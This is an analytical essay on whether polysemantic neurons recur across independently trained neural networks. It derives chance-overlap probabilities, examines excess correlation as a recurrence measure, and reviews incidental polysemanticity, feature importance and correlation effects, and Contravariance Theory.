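A correlation between activations doesn't require anyone to list features. To see how it relates to feature sets, suppose that two neurons each add up k features, with equal strength. The features are independent and each has variance $v$. Let $S$ and $T$ be the two feature sets, so that the activations are

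$$a = \sum_{i \in S} x_i, \qquad b = \sum_{i \in T} x_i.$$

The variances of independent features add up, so each neuron has variance $kv$. Only shared features contribute to the covariance, and each contributes $v$. If the neurons share j features, the covariance is $jv$, and the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{jv}{\sqrt{kv}\,\sqrt{kv}} = \frac{j}{k}.$$

Two neurons that share two of their three features thus have a correlation of 2/3. In the invented networks A and B, such neurons had a correlation of only 1/3 because the features weren't independent, since exactly one of the six was present at a time. With thousands of features, the correlation is very close to j/k even if only one feature appears at a time.

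If the neurons have different numbers of features, $k_1$ and $k_2$, the same steps give $j/\sqrt{k_1 k_2}$. Longon and colleagues work out the case in which one neuron has a single feature and the other mixes that feature with others. The correlation is then

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}},$$

which is 0.71 for a two-feature neuron, 0.58 for a three-feature neuron and 0.45 for a five-feature neuron. A polysemantic neuron can therefore correlate better with a monosemantic neuron than with another polysemantic one. If two three-feature neurons share one feature, their correlation is only 0.33.

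### How much overlap to expect by chance

Under the equal-odds model, partial overlap is far more common than an exact match. Take a neuron with k features. There are $\binom{k}{j}$ ways to choose which j of them another neuron shares, and $\binom{F-k}{k-j}$ ways to choose the other neuron's remaining features. Multiplying these and dividing by the number of possible feature sets gives the chance that one neuron shares exactly j features. With m neurons to search, the expected number of such partners is

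$$m\,\frac{\binom{k}{j}\binom{F-k}{k-j}}{\binom{F}{k}} \approx m\,\binom{k}{j}^2\frac{j!}{F^j}.$$

The approximation holds when F is much larger than k². Each additional shared feature puts another factor of F in the denominator. The table again uses F = 20,000 and m = 98,304, and assumes that every neuron has the same k.

| Features per neuron (k) | Shared features (j) | Correlation (j/k) | Expected partners |
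|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 44 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 123 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.000007 |

A two-feature neuron will almost certainly have a partner that shares one feature, and a five-feature neuron will have more than a hundred. But a partner that shares two features is unlikely, even for a five-feature neuron. The best correlation that arises by chance for a neuron with k features is therefore usually 1/k, which is 0.5 for two features, 0.33 for three and 0.2 for five.

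The effect of k, the number of features per neuron, depends heavily on how we score a match. Going from one feature to two cuts the expected number of exact partners by a factor of 10,000 but only halves the best correlation. If partial overlap counts, matches get weaker as k grows but don't disappear.

A larger F makes even partial overlap rarer. With a million features, a two-feature neuron has 0.4 expected partners that share one feature, so most such neurons would have none. A five-feature neuron would still have about 2.5, because it has more features to share.

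### When one feature dominates

Real neurons needn't respond equally strongly to all their features. If two neurons respond to feature i with strengths $s_i$ and $t_i$, and the features are still independent with equal variance, the correlation becomes

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i s_i t_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i t_i^2}}.$$

Suppose that both neurons respond to cat faces with strength 1. The first also responds to car fronts and metal poles, and the second to clock faces and boats, each with strength 0.3. They share one feature out of three, but their correlation is

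$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^2} = \frac{1}{1.18} \approx 0.85.$$

If the strengths were equal, the correlation would be 0.33. Squaring the strengths makes the weak features count for little, so a neuron can have many of them before the correlation drops much. If each neuron had nine weak features instead of two, all different, the correlation would still be 0.55.

To match a neuron with one dominant feature by correlation, another neuron only has to have the same dominant feature. With F = 20,000, the probability that such a neuron exists by chance is 99%, the same as for a monosemantic neuron. The correlation will be at least 0.85, but the weak features will almost certainly differ, so the neuron recurs when matches are scored by correlation but not when they are scored by feature sets.

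A feature can also dominate the correlation because it is common. Suppose two neurons each respond equally strongly to two features. They share one feature, which is present in 10% of inputs, while their other features differ and are each present in 0.1%. The common feature has about 90 times the variance of either rare one, so the correlation between the neurons is 0.99. The near-duplicate neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found may be an example of this.

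The nonlinear function can make the strongest feature dominate even more. If the features appear one at a time and a ReLU neuron has a bias of −0.2, strengths of 1, 0.3 and 0.3 become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The correlation between the two cat-face neurons then rises from 0.85 to 0.97.

### Excess correlation

Gurnee and colleagues score recurrence with a quantity they call excess correlation. For a neuron i in model a, they calculate it as follows.

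1. They run model a and another model m on the same 100 million tokens of text. The activations of neuron i form one long list of numbers, with one number per token.
2. They calculate the correlation $\rho_{i,j}$ between this list and the list of every neuron j in model m, and keep the highest.
3. They take the neurons in a layer of model m and replace them with an equal number of random mixtures. Each mixture is a weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer, with weights drawn from a normal distribution.
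4. They calculate the correlation $\bar\rho_{i,j}$ of neuron i with each mixture and again keep the highest. This is the baseline.
5. They subtract the baseline from the highest correlation in step 2, and average the result over the four other models.

As a formula, with M for the set of other models,

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}\right).$$

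Gurnee and colleagues would have needed 36 petabytes to store all the activations for two models, so they kept running totals and calculated the correlations from those at the end.

The baseline tests whether individual neurons matter. A random mixture, like a random rotation, keeps the information in a layer but destroys its neurons. If model m represented the same things as model a along unrelated directions, its neurons would match neuron i no better than the mixtures do, and the excess would be near zero. Both the neurons and the mixtures would still correlate somewhat with neuron i, for instance if most of a layer's neurons became more active on the same kind of text. Subtracting the baseline removes this shared correlation.

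The baseline is small when the neurons in a layer are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Suppose a layer has 4,096 such neurons, and one of them is a perfect partner for neuron i. A typical mixture has a correlation of about ±1/√4096, or ±0.016, with that partner, and the best of 4,096 mixtures reaches about 0.06. A perfect partner in every model would therefore give an excess of about 0.94. Real neurons in a layer are correlated with one another, which can raise the baseline.

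### What a threshold of 0.5 establishes

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though they say that there is no principled threshold. This means that its best correlation, averaged over the four other models, is more than 0.5 above the baseline. The neuron's activity tends to rise and fall with that of single neurons in the other models, and random mixtures of neurons don't reproduce this. This is good evidence of recurrence in the sense of correlated activity, but the matched neurons can still differ greatly, since a correlation of 0.5 means that one neuron's activity accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other's.

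The baseline doesn't correct for chance overlap between feature sets. If features were assigned to neurons at random, a two-feature neuron would still have partners with a correlation of 0.5, and subtracting a baseline of 0.06 would leave an excess of 0.44. Removing chance overlap would require knowing the features, redistributing them over the neurons at random, and measuring the correlations again.

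If all neurons have equally strong features and the same k, the threshold of 0.5 works quite well. It narrowly excludes two-feature neurons that share one feature. Three-feature neurons that share two can pass, as can five-feature neurons that share three, but the table shows that both are rare by chance. A polysemantic neuron that passes probably shares most of its features with its partners, and training must have favored that combination.

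Both assumptions can fail. A neuron with one dominant feature can easily pass by matching neurons that share only that feature. A neuron can also pass by matching monosemantic neurons in the other models. If 10% of each model's neurons were monosemantic and the rest had two features, there would be a 63% chance that any given model had a monosemantic neuron for one of a two-feature neuron's features. The two-feature neuron's best correlation would be 0.71 in models that had one and 0.5 in the others, or about 0.63 on average. That is 0.57 above the ideal baseline of 0.06, so the neuron would count as universal even though no other model had a neuron with the same two features.

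An exact match in features can also fail if the two neurons respond to those features with different strengths. If one responds to cat faces with strength 1 and car fronts with strength 0.2, and the other does the reverse, their correlation is only 0.38.

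## Features that share a neuron because of random initialization

The equal-odds model treats every combination of features as equally likely to share a neuron, but it doesn't explain how training could produce random combinations. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) describe a possible mechanism in *Incidental polysemanticity*. A network starts with random weights, so one neuron may by chance respond slightly more than any other to two unrelated features, such as dogs and airplanes. Training can then strengthen both responses until the neuron represents both features. They call this polysemanticity incidental because it can happen even when the network has enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

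### The toy network

Their network is an autoencoder, which has to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. It has F features and m neurons, with m at least as large as F. Each feature i has a list of m weights, $W_i$, with one weight per neuron. If the input contains only feature i, the activation of neuron k is the weight $W_{ik}$. The network uses the same weights to read the features back out and applies a ReLU at the end:

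$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W W^\top x).$$

The network has no biases, and its hidden layer is linear, so the hidden activations can be negative. Every training input contains exactly one feature.

When the input is feature i, the output for feature j is $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)$. It should be 1 if j is i and 0 otherwise. The loss adds up the squared errors and a penalty on the size of the activations:

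$$L = \sum_i \Big[ (1-\|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)^2 + \lambda \|W_i\|_1 \Big].$$

Here $\|W_i\|^2$ is the sum of the feature's squared weights, $\|W_i\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, this network would have no privileged basis, because rotating the hidden layer would leave the loss unchanged.

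One good solution gives every feature its own neuron, with a weight of 1. Another assigns two features to each neuron, with a weight of 1 for one feature and −1 for the other. Suppose cat faces and car fronts share a neuron this way. A car front then gives the neuron an activation of −1, which would make the cat-face output −1, but the ReLU turns this into 0. Both solutions have the same loss, so minimizing the loss does not favor monosemantic neurons.

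### Three forces on each feature's weights

Apart from constant factors, gradient descent changes the weights of feature i at the rate

$$\frac{dW_i}{dt} = \underbrace{(1-\|W_i\|^2)\,W_i}_{\text{feature benefit}} - \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)\,W_j}_{\text{interference}} - \underbrace{\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(W_i)}_{\text{sparsity penalty}}.$$

Feature benefit enlarges all a feature's weights in proportion to their size, until their squares add up to about 1. Interference pushes apart any two features that activate similar neurons with the same signs. The sparsity penalty pulls every nonzero weight towards zero at the same constant rate.

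Because feature benefit is proportional and the penalty is constant, large weights grow and small ones shrink. Ignoring interference, the dividing line is

$$\theta = \frac{\lambda}{1-\|W_i\|^2}.$$

For example, if λ is 0.01 and the squared weights add up to 0.9, the threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.3 grows and a weight of 0.05 shrinks. Once the squares add up to 0.98, the threshold is 0.5, and the weight of 0.3 starts to shrink too. This continues until the feature has only one weight left, which Lecomte and colleagues calculate takes a training time of about 1/λ. The gaps between a feature's weights widen but their order doesn't change, so the last weight left is the one that was largest at the start. Since the starting weights are random, that weight is equally likely to belong to any neuron.

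Interference is weak at first if there are many more neurons than features. With equal numbers, it starts out about as strong as feature benefit, but the overlaps that cause it shrink exponentially fast. Interference becomes important later, when two features have few weights left and share one neuron. If their weights on that neuron have opposite signs, the ReLU removes the overlap and both weights survive. If the signs are the same, interference pushes both weights toward zero, and the smaller one shrinks proportionally faster. One or both soon reach zero, and a different neuron represents any feature that lost its weight on this one.

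When they count shared neurons, Lecomte and colleagues assume that a feature's largest weight usually stays the largest once interference is included, but they have no proof of this.

### How many neurons end up with two features

Two features have the same strongest neuron at the start with probability 1/m, and their weights on it have opposite signs half the time. There are F(F − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is

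$$\frac{F(F-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{2} \approx \frac{F^2}{4m}.$$

Lecomte and colleagues tested this by training networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of neurons, as predicted, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate. The formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons for m = 256, 16 for m = 1,024 and 4 for m = 4,096. So when there are as many neurons as features, about a quarter of the neurons have two features, another quarter have none, and the rest have one. Adding neurons is an inefficient way to prevent polysemanticity, because with 256 features the expected number of polysemantic neurons drops below one only when there are more than about 16,000 neurons.

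It may seem odd that the formula works when m = F, because three or more features will often have the same strongest neuron, and they can't all stay there. But each neuron has room for one feature with a positive weight and one with a negative weight. If 256 features fill 512 such places at random, the expected number of neurons with both places filled is

$$256 \times \frac{256 \times 255}{512 \times 511} \approx 64.$$

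The features that have to move therefore make up for the collisions that don't last.

### The same pair in two runs

Lecomte and colleagues counted polysemantic neurons within single training runs. The conclusions here about two seeds are derived from their model and are not among their results.

A given pair of features shares a neuron in one run with probability 1/(2m). If a second run has different starting weights, its pairs are independent of those in the first, so the pair shares a neuron in both runs with probability 1/(4m²). There are about F²/2 pairs, so the expected number that recur is about F²/(8m²). The same reasoning applies to monosemantic neurons, where a neuron recurs if its feature also has its own neuron in the other run.

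| Neurons (m) | Two-feature neurons in one run | Expected in both runs | Monosemantic neurons in one run | Expected in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 0.12 | 128 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 0.008 | 224 | 196 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.0005 | 248 | 240 |

With 256 neurons, a monosemantic neuron has about a 50% chance of an exact match in the other run, while a two-feature neuron has about a 1 in 500 chance. With 4,096 neurons, these chances are 97% and about 1 in 8,000. Adding neurons makes polysemantic neurons rarer and the remaining ones less likely to recur.

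The equal-odds model gives the same answer. There are 32,640 possible pairs of 256 features, so if each run has 64 random pairs, two runs would share 64²/32,640, or about 0.12, on average. The answers match because the toy network meets the model's assumptions. All its features are interchangeable, so every pair is equally likely. The starting weights are the only source of randomness in its equations, so two runs with the same starting weights would end up with the same pairs.

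### Neurons with more than two features

A neuron in this network can't have three features, because two of them would need weights of the same sign, and the network uses signs to tell features apart. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that a network could also tell two features apart by context, if they never occur in the same context. More than two features could then share a neuron.

A simpler model covers larger feature sets. Suppose that each feature lands on one of the m neurons at random, with no limit on how many can share. If k features share a neuron in one run, the first can land anywhere in the second run, and each of the other k − 1 has a 1/m chance of landing on the same neuron. The probability that they all meet again is therefore

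$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{k-1} = m^{-(k-1)}.$$

An exact match also requires the other F − k features to land on other neurons, which happens with probability about $e^{-F/m}$ when k is small. The table compares the two models for a layer with 4,096 neurons and 20,000 features. The last column assumes every neuron in the other network has k features.

| Features per neuron (k) | Same features meet again | Exact match if features land at random | Expected exact matches under equal odds |
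|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 4 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 5 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

If features land at random, each additional feature divides the chance of a match by about 4,096. Under equal odds, the divisor starts at 10,000 and falls to 6,700, 5,000 and then 4,000. Matches become rare at a similar rate in both models, though the two models measure different things. When features land at random, the average neuron has 4.9 features, and only about 4% of neurons have exactly one. The two models agree exactly if the equal-odds calculation searches only the neurons that have k features.

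Partial overlap is again more common. With these numbers, about 12 pairs of features would share a neuron in both runs, usually along with other features that differ between runs. The expected number of triples of features that share a neuron in both runs is 0.005.

In real networks, a feature often activates several neurons, and training may arrange features in an orderly way. Elhage and colleagues saw this in a toy network with ten features and five neurons. When each feature was present in at most 4% of inputs, each corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if every feature has a different pair, each neuron has four features. Suppose a second network uses the same scheme but assigns features to pairs at random. There are 210 possible sets of four features, and the second network's neurons have five of these sets, so the chance that a given neuron in the first network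 has a match in the second is 5/210, or 2.4%. The equal-odds model gives the same figure, so an orderly arrangement doesn't make neurons more likely to recur if the assignment is random.

### If features appear together

A commenter on the original post objected that the result probably depends on never showing the network two features at once. The commenter expected polysemanticity to fall sharply, probably to zero, if features appeared independently and often enough. This might happen because two features that share a neuron can cancel out. If cat faces and car fronts share a neuron with weights of 1 and −1, an input with both gives an activation of 0, and the network detects neither. Separate neurons would avoid this error.

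Lecomte replied that the assumption is fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that it would be good to test this. The objection matters more when the features are common. If cat faces and car fronts each appear independently in 0.1% of inputs, only one in a thousand inputs with a cat face also has a car front, compared with one in ten if each appears in 10% of inputs.

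*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) reports the closest experiment. Networks with 1,024 neurons were trained to recover 512 features, about eight of them present at a time, from a compressed input of 64 numbers. Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. With the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. With low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic, even though training had continued well after the loss stopped falling.

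So networks can keep avoidable polysemantic neurons even when features appear together. But this doesn't show that features sharing a neuron because of random initialization will keep sharing it. Most of the polysemantic neurons responded to most of the features, whereas Lecomte's mechanism produces neurons that respond to two. The compressed input also makes it harder to isolate the effect of features appearing together, because the networks became more polysemantic when more features were present than the 64 input numbers could separate. A direct test would vary how often features appear together in Lecomte's network.

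Features can also share a unit because they often appear together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that sparse autoencoders become polysemantic when features are often present at the same time, because the autoencoders have to reconstruct their input accurately with few active units. Either effect would make the pairs less random. If the data ruled out the same half of all pairs in both runs, and each run still had 64 pairs that shared a neuron, the expected number of those pairs common to both runs would double from 0.12 to 0.25.

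### Without the sparsity penalty

Networks rarely have this kind of penalty, and most neurons have a nonlinear function instead. A ReLU neuron can't use a negative activation to represent a second feature. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a 2024 workshop paper by Lecomte and colleagues, shows that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity. In their 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues consider the mechanism to be established in simplified settings. They add that you can't tell just from finding a polysemantic neuron whether this mechanism or a shortage of neurons caused it.

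Random starting weights can have a lasting effect even without a sparsity penalty. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a two-layer ReLU network that learns a single linear function from small starting weights. Early in training, all neurons grow at the same rate, so their initial differences persist. Each neuron's final contribution is proportional to the square of a quantity that depends on its initial size and direction, so a neuron with twice the quantity of another on the same side of the function contributes four times as much. The smaller contribution remains, whereas the sparsity penalty would have removed it. The network also has only one function to learn, so no unrelated features could share a neuron.

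In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary networks on data from 25 clusters, each with a different input direction that determined the answer. Each network had 4,096 neurons, far more than it needed. In the ReLU networks, only about 16% of the active neurons had weights that closely matched a single cluster, and about two-thirds of those got most of their activation from that cluster. Even counting the 25 cluster centers and 25 predictive directions as 50 separate features, Lecomte's formula predicts only 0.15 polysemantic neurons. Random collisions between pairs of features therefore can't explain why so many neurons in these networks failed to specialize.

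## Why some feature combinations may be likelier than others

In Lecomte's toy network, every pair of features was equally likely to share a neuron because the features were interchangeable. The same reasoning applies to larger feature sets. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a layer of 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. Shi and colleagues report that each feature in the trained network uses 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. The task treats all features alike, so swapping two of them throughout the network leaves the loss unchanged, and a random start is equally likely to lead to either version. All 140 trillion sets of 11 features are therefore equally likely, and for a neuron with 11 features, the expected number of neurons with the same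 set in a second run is at most 4 × 10⁻¹³.

Real features differ in how much they affect the loss and in which other features they tend to appear with. Cat faces, for example, often appear with cat legs but rarely with clock faces. If training responds to these differences, some combinations will be more likely than others in every network trained on the same data.

### Unequal odds

Two networks can tend toward the same feature combinations and still be independent, like two people rolling copies of the same loaded die. If the die lands on six half the time and on each other number a tenth of the time, the chance of a match is 0.5² + 5 × 0.1², or 0.30, compared with about 0.17 for fair dice.

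Suppose that a neuron has feature set $i$ with probability $p_i$, and that these probabilities are the same in both networks. A neuron with set $i$ then has $m p_i$ expected partners. Such neurons make up a share $p_i$ of the first network on average, so the expected number of partners of a randomly chosen neuron is

$$m \sum_i p_i^2.$$

If N sets are equally likely, the sum is 1/N and we get back the equal-odds formula. In general, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$ acts as the effective number of sets. For the six-sided loaded die, it is 3.3. The effective number is never larger than the actual number, so unequal odds can only increase the average number of partners.

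Matches would be common only if some feature combinations were much likelier than others. For a neuron in GPT2-medium to have one match on average, the effective number of combinations must fall to 98,304. With 20,000 features, that is 2,000 times smaller than the number of possible combinations for two-feature neurons, and 14 million times smaller for three-feature neurons.

The average number of partners can also be misleading. If 1% of neurons have the same popular pair of features and the rest have pairs drawn at random from 200 million, the average is 9.8, but only because each neuron with the popular pair has about 983 partners. Each of the other neurons still has an expected 0.0005 partners.

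### Mixing within groups

In a more even example, the 20,000 features fall into 200 groups of 100, and neurons mix only features from the same group. Every set of features from a single group is equally likely, and the search again covers 98,304 neurons.

| Features per neuron (k) | Possible sets | Expected partners with groups | Expected partners under equal odds | Matched pairs with groups, if every neuron has k features |
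|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 483,000 |
| 2 | 990,000 | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 9,800 |
| 3 | 32 million | 0.003 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 300 |
| 4 | 784 million | 0.0001 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 12 |
| 5 | 15 billion | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.6 |

The odds still fall with each added feature, but far more slowly. The second feature divides the expected number of partners by about 50, compared with 10,000 under equal odds, and the third divides it by 33, compared with 6,700. A given three-feature neuron has about a 1 in 300 chance of a partner, but across the whole network we would expect about 300 matched pairs of three-feature neurons, compared with 0.007 under equal odds. A search could therefore find many matches even if most polysemantic neurons have no partner.

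Smaller groups would make matches common. With ten features per group, a two-feature neuron would have 1.1 matches on average. Neurons with three to five features would average one match if each group had about seven features.

The opposite rule, that features from the same group can never share a neuron, has almost no effect, because it would exclude only 0.5% of all pairs and 1.5% of all sets of three. To make matches much more common, the data have to narrow down which features a given feature can share a neuron with, rather than just determine which features stay apart.

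### Importance and capacity

Importance affects whether a feature shares at all. Scherlis and colleagues measure this with a feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension it gets. If $w_i$ is the list of weights that connect feature $i$ to the neurons, its capacity is

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

The numerator measures the feature's own signal, and the denominator adds the interference from every other feature to that signal. If two features have equally long weight vectors pointing in opposite directions, each has a capacity of 1/2. If three features have equally long weight vectors spaced evenly around a circle, each has a capacity of 2/3.

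The most important features get a full dimension, the least important get nothing, and the rest share dimensions so that a little more capacity would help each of them equally. This determines which features have to share, but not which ones share with each other. In the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, the expected loss depends only on each feature's capacity and the length of its weight vector, so two arrangements with the same capacities and lengths have the same expected loss, even if every feature shares with different features.

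Scherlis and colleagues also derived the structure of all weight matrices that use their full capacity. The features fall into blocks, and each feature interferes only with others in its own block. Rotating the dimensions changes how a block is spread over the neurons, and reordering the features changes which features are in it, but neither changes the block structure. The block structure therefore doesn't determine which features any neuron represents.

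For example, suppose 12 independent, equally important features form six blocks of two, and each block has its own neuron. There are 10,395 ways to pair 12 features, all with the same loss. A given pair has a 1 in 11 chance of recurring in a second network. The equal-odds model gives the same answer, because there are six neurons and 66 possible pairs. Small blocks like these are typical of Elhage and colleagues' toy models when features are equally important. In the quadratic model, all the features that share neurons are in one large block, so a neuron typically mixes many of them.

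Importance can have a stronger effect on which features share neurons in a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 toy networks at each sparsity level and showed the one with the lowest loss. The networks had ten features and five neurons, and each feature was 25% less important than the one before. The best solution had the same configuration of weights over whole ranges of sparsity. When each feature was present in 20% to 50% of inputs, the three most important features had their own neurons. The next three shared the remaining two neurons, with one feature activating both and the others activating one each.

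In this solution, importance limits the sharing to three particular features. Even if the feature that activated both neurons were chosen at random from these three, each of the two polysemantic neurons would have a 2/3 chance of an exact match in a second network with the same kind of solution. If all 45 possible pairs of ten features were equally likely, that chance would be about 4%.

At a density of 12%, one neuron seemed to separate the more important of six features that shared neurons from the less important, so importance fully determines that neuron's feature set. Three other neurons each combined two of the more important features with one of the less important. If the less important features were assigned at random, each of these three neurons would have a 1/3 chance of an exact match, compared with about 3% if all combinations were equally likely.

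These are the best of 1,000 runs, and Elhage and colleagues say only that typical solutions were often similar. The differences in importance between successive features were also large. In a network with thousands of features, many would be almost equally important, so importance could at most limit each neuron to features of similar rank. If neurons mixed features only within bands of 100 consecutive ranks, this would be the same as the grouped example.

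### Features that appear together or never meet

Elhage and colleagues asked whether polysemantic neurons in different models should group the same features. They noted that if the groupings were random, comparing models would be a way to detect polysemantic neurons. But they expected the groupings not to be random, because correlations between features strongly influenced how features were arranged in their toy models.

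*Toy Models of Superposition* tested features that always appeared together and features that never did. With two correlated pairs and two dimensions, the networks put the features of each pair at right angles, where they don't interfere. With three correlated pairs there wasn't room for this, so the networks put the features of a pair side by side. When features were less sparse, some pairs merged into a single direction, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. The networks put two features that never appeared together in opposite directions.

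How well this predicts a feature's partner depends on the number of alternatives. When each feature had only one other that it was never active with, the data determined every opposite pair. In another experiment, six features formed two correlated sets of three, and the network had three dimensions. Training tended to place each feature opposite one from the other set. There are six equally good ways to do this, so a given opposite pair has a 1/3 chance of recurring. The chance would be 1/5 if any two features could be opposite each other.

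In real data, a rare feature has thousands of others that it almost never appears with, so keeping correlated features on separate neurons excludes hardly any combinations. A preference for combining features that never appear together may not narrow the choice much either. Independent rare features hardly ever appear together, so replacing one of them with a feature that never appears with the other would barely reduce the loss.

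These experiments also concern directions, because the hidden layers had no nonlinear function and hence no privileged basis. With ReLU neurons, features in opposite directions may not share a neuron. In the solution where three features shared two neurons, two of the features activated one neuron each and had opposite directions before the ReLU. Each shared its neuron only with the third feature, whose direction was at right angles to theirs.

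With realistic data, correlated features may stay close even when they could be further apart. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress lists showing which of 10,000 words occurred in a passage of text. When the hidden layer had 200 dimensions, related words formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but came back with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the names of the months formed a circle in calendar order.

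Some feature combinations may be likelier because interference can help when features are correlated. A text that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so a network can use one word to help reconstruct the other. Using correlations this way also takes smaller weights. Storing 10,000 words separately and filtering out the interference requires weights whose squares add up to about 10,000. If the data can be projected onto 200 dimensions with little loss, the total is only about 200.

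*Spectral Superposition* (2026) makes a related distinction between incidental interference and structural interference, which reflects relationships in the data. In its example, the features of a hand game share one subspace and those of a coin share another at right angles to it, which resembles mixing within groups. But a neuron that mixes related features, such as months, isn't polysemantic in the usual sense.

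Clusters and circles of features don't determine which features share a neuron either. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that strong correlations between features led toy classifiers trained from different seeds to nearly the same angles between them. But rotating all the features together preserves those angles while changing which features line up with each neuron's axis.

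### Contravariance Theory

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) make the most ambitious case for shared neurons. They want to explain why trained networks resemble one another and the brain, and they start from the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. They prove that, under certain conditions, two networks that agree in a loose sense must also agree neuron by neuron.

Let $z$ be the list of inputs to a layer's nonlinear functions, with one weighted sum per neuron. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map turns one list into the other for every input:

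$$z^B = T z^A + c.$$

Here $T$ is a matrix that loses no information, and $c$ is a list of constants. They are strongly aligned if each neuron in one network corresponds to a single neuron in the other, apart from a scale factor:

$$z^B_{\pi(j)} = \alpha_j z^A_j,$$

where $\pi(j)$ is the neuron in B that corresponds to neuron $j$ in A. With a positive scale factor, this is stricter than an exact match in feature sets, because the relative strengths of the features also have to be the same. The theorem for ReLU networks also allows negative factors, which would mean that one neuron is active exactly where the other is silent.

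The invented networks A and B, in which cat face and clock face trade places, show the difference between the two kinds of alignment. They have no feature set in common, yet every neuron in B is a weighted sum of the neurons in A. For example,

$$z^B_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z^A_1 - z^A_2 + z^A_3 + z^A_4\right).$$

A cat face activates A's neurons 1 and 2, which cancel, so B's neuron 1 stays inactive. A car front activates A's neurons 1 and 3, which add up to an activation of 1 in B. The two networks are therefore weakly but not strongly aligned.

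This is possible because, without a bias, their weighted sums are never negative, so their ReLUs have no effect. Yamins and Nayebi exclude such cases by considering only used neurons. A ReLU neuron is used if its weighted sum is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and its activation affects the next layer.

They also need a measure of how hard the task is. Let $r$ be the smallest number of used neurons in the layer with which any network of that architecture can reach a given loss, and let $d$ be the number of neurons in the layer. The theorem says that if two networks are weakly aligned at this layer and the next, every used neuron has its own counterpart in the other network. For a network that reaches the given loss,

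$$\text{share of neurons matched} \geq \frac{r}{d}.$$

If the task requires 3,000 used neurons and the layer has 4,096, at least 73% of the neurons match.

### Why the neurons have to match

The proof depends on the bend in the ReLU. If every neuron in A and B has a bias of −0.5 and feature strengths range from 0 to 1, then A's neuron 1 switches on when the strengths of cat face, car front and cat leg add up to more than 0.5. B's neuron 1 does the same for clock face, car front and cat leg. The layers are still weakly aligned, but the next layers can't be.

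1. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the next layer's weighted sums are an affine function of this layer's.
2. When a used neuron switches on, the slope of that function changes by an amount that depends on the neuron's outgoing weights. The function therefore has a bend there.
3. An affine map that loses no information can neither remove a bend nor create one. If the next layers are weakly aligned, A and B must have all their bends in the same places.
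4. Each bend lies where a single neuron's weighted sum is zero. Two neurons with the same zero boundary have proportional weighted sums, so they correspond to each other.

The last step requires each neuron to have its own boundary, because duplicate neurons would bend the function in the same place. Yamins and Nayebi prove a similar result for softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, by comparing curvature instead of bends.

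A second theorem assumes less agreement. Suppose two networks are weakly aligned only in their final layer, and every layer is minimal, meaning roughly that each neuron makes a contribution the others can't reproduce. Then the neurons in the layer before must match, except for special weight values that have probability zero if weights are drawn at random. The same argument then applies to each earlier layer in turn, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering. The theorem also rules out the negative scale factors.

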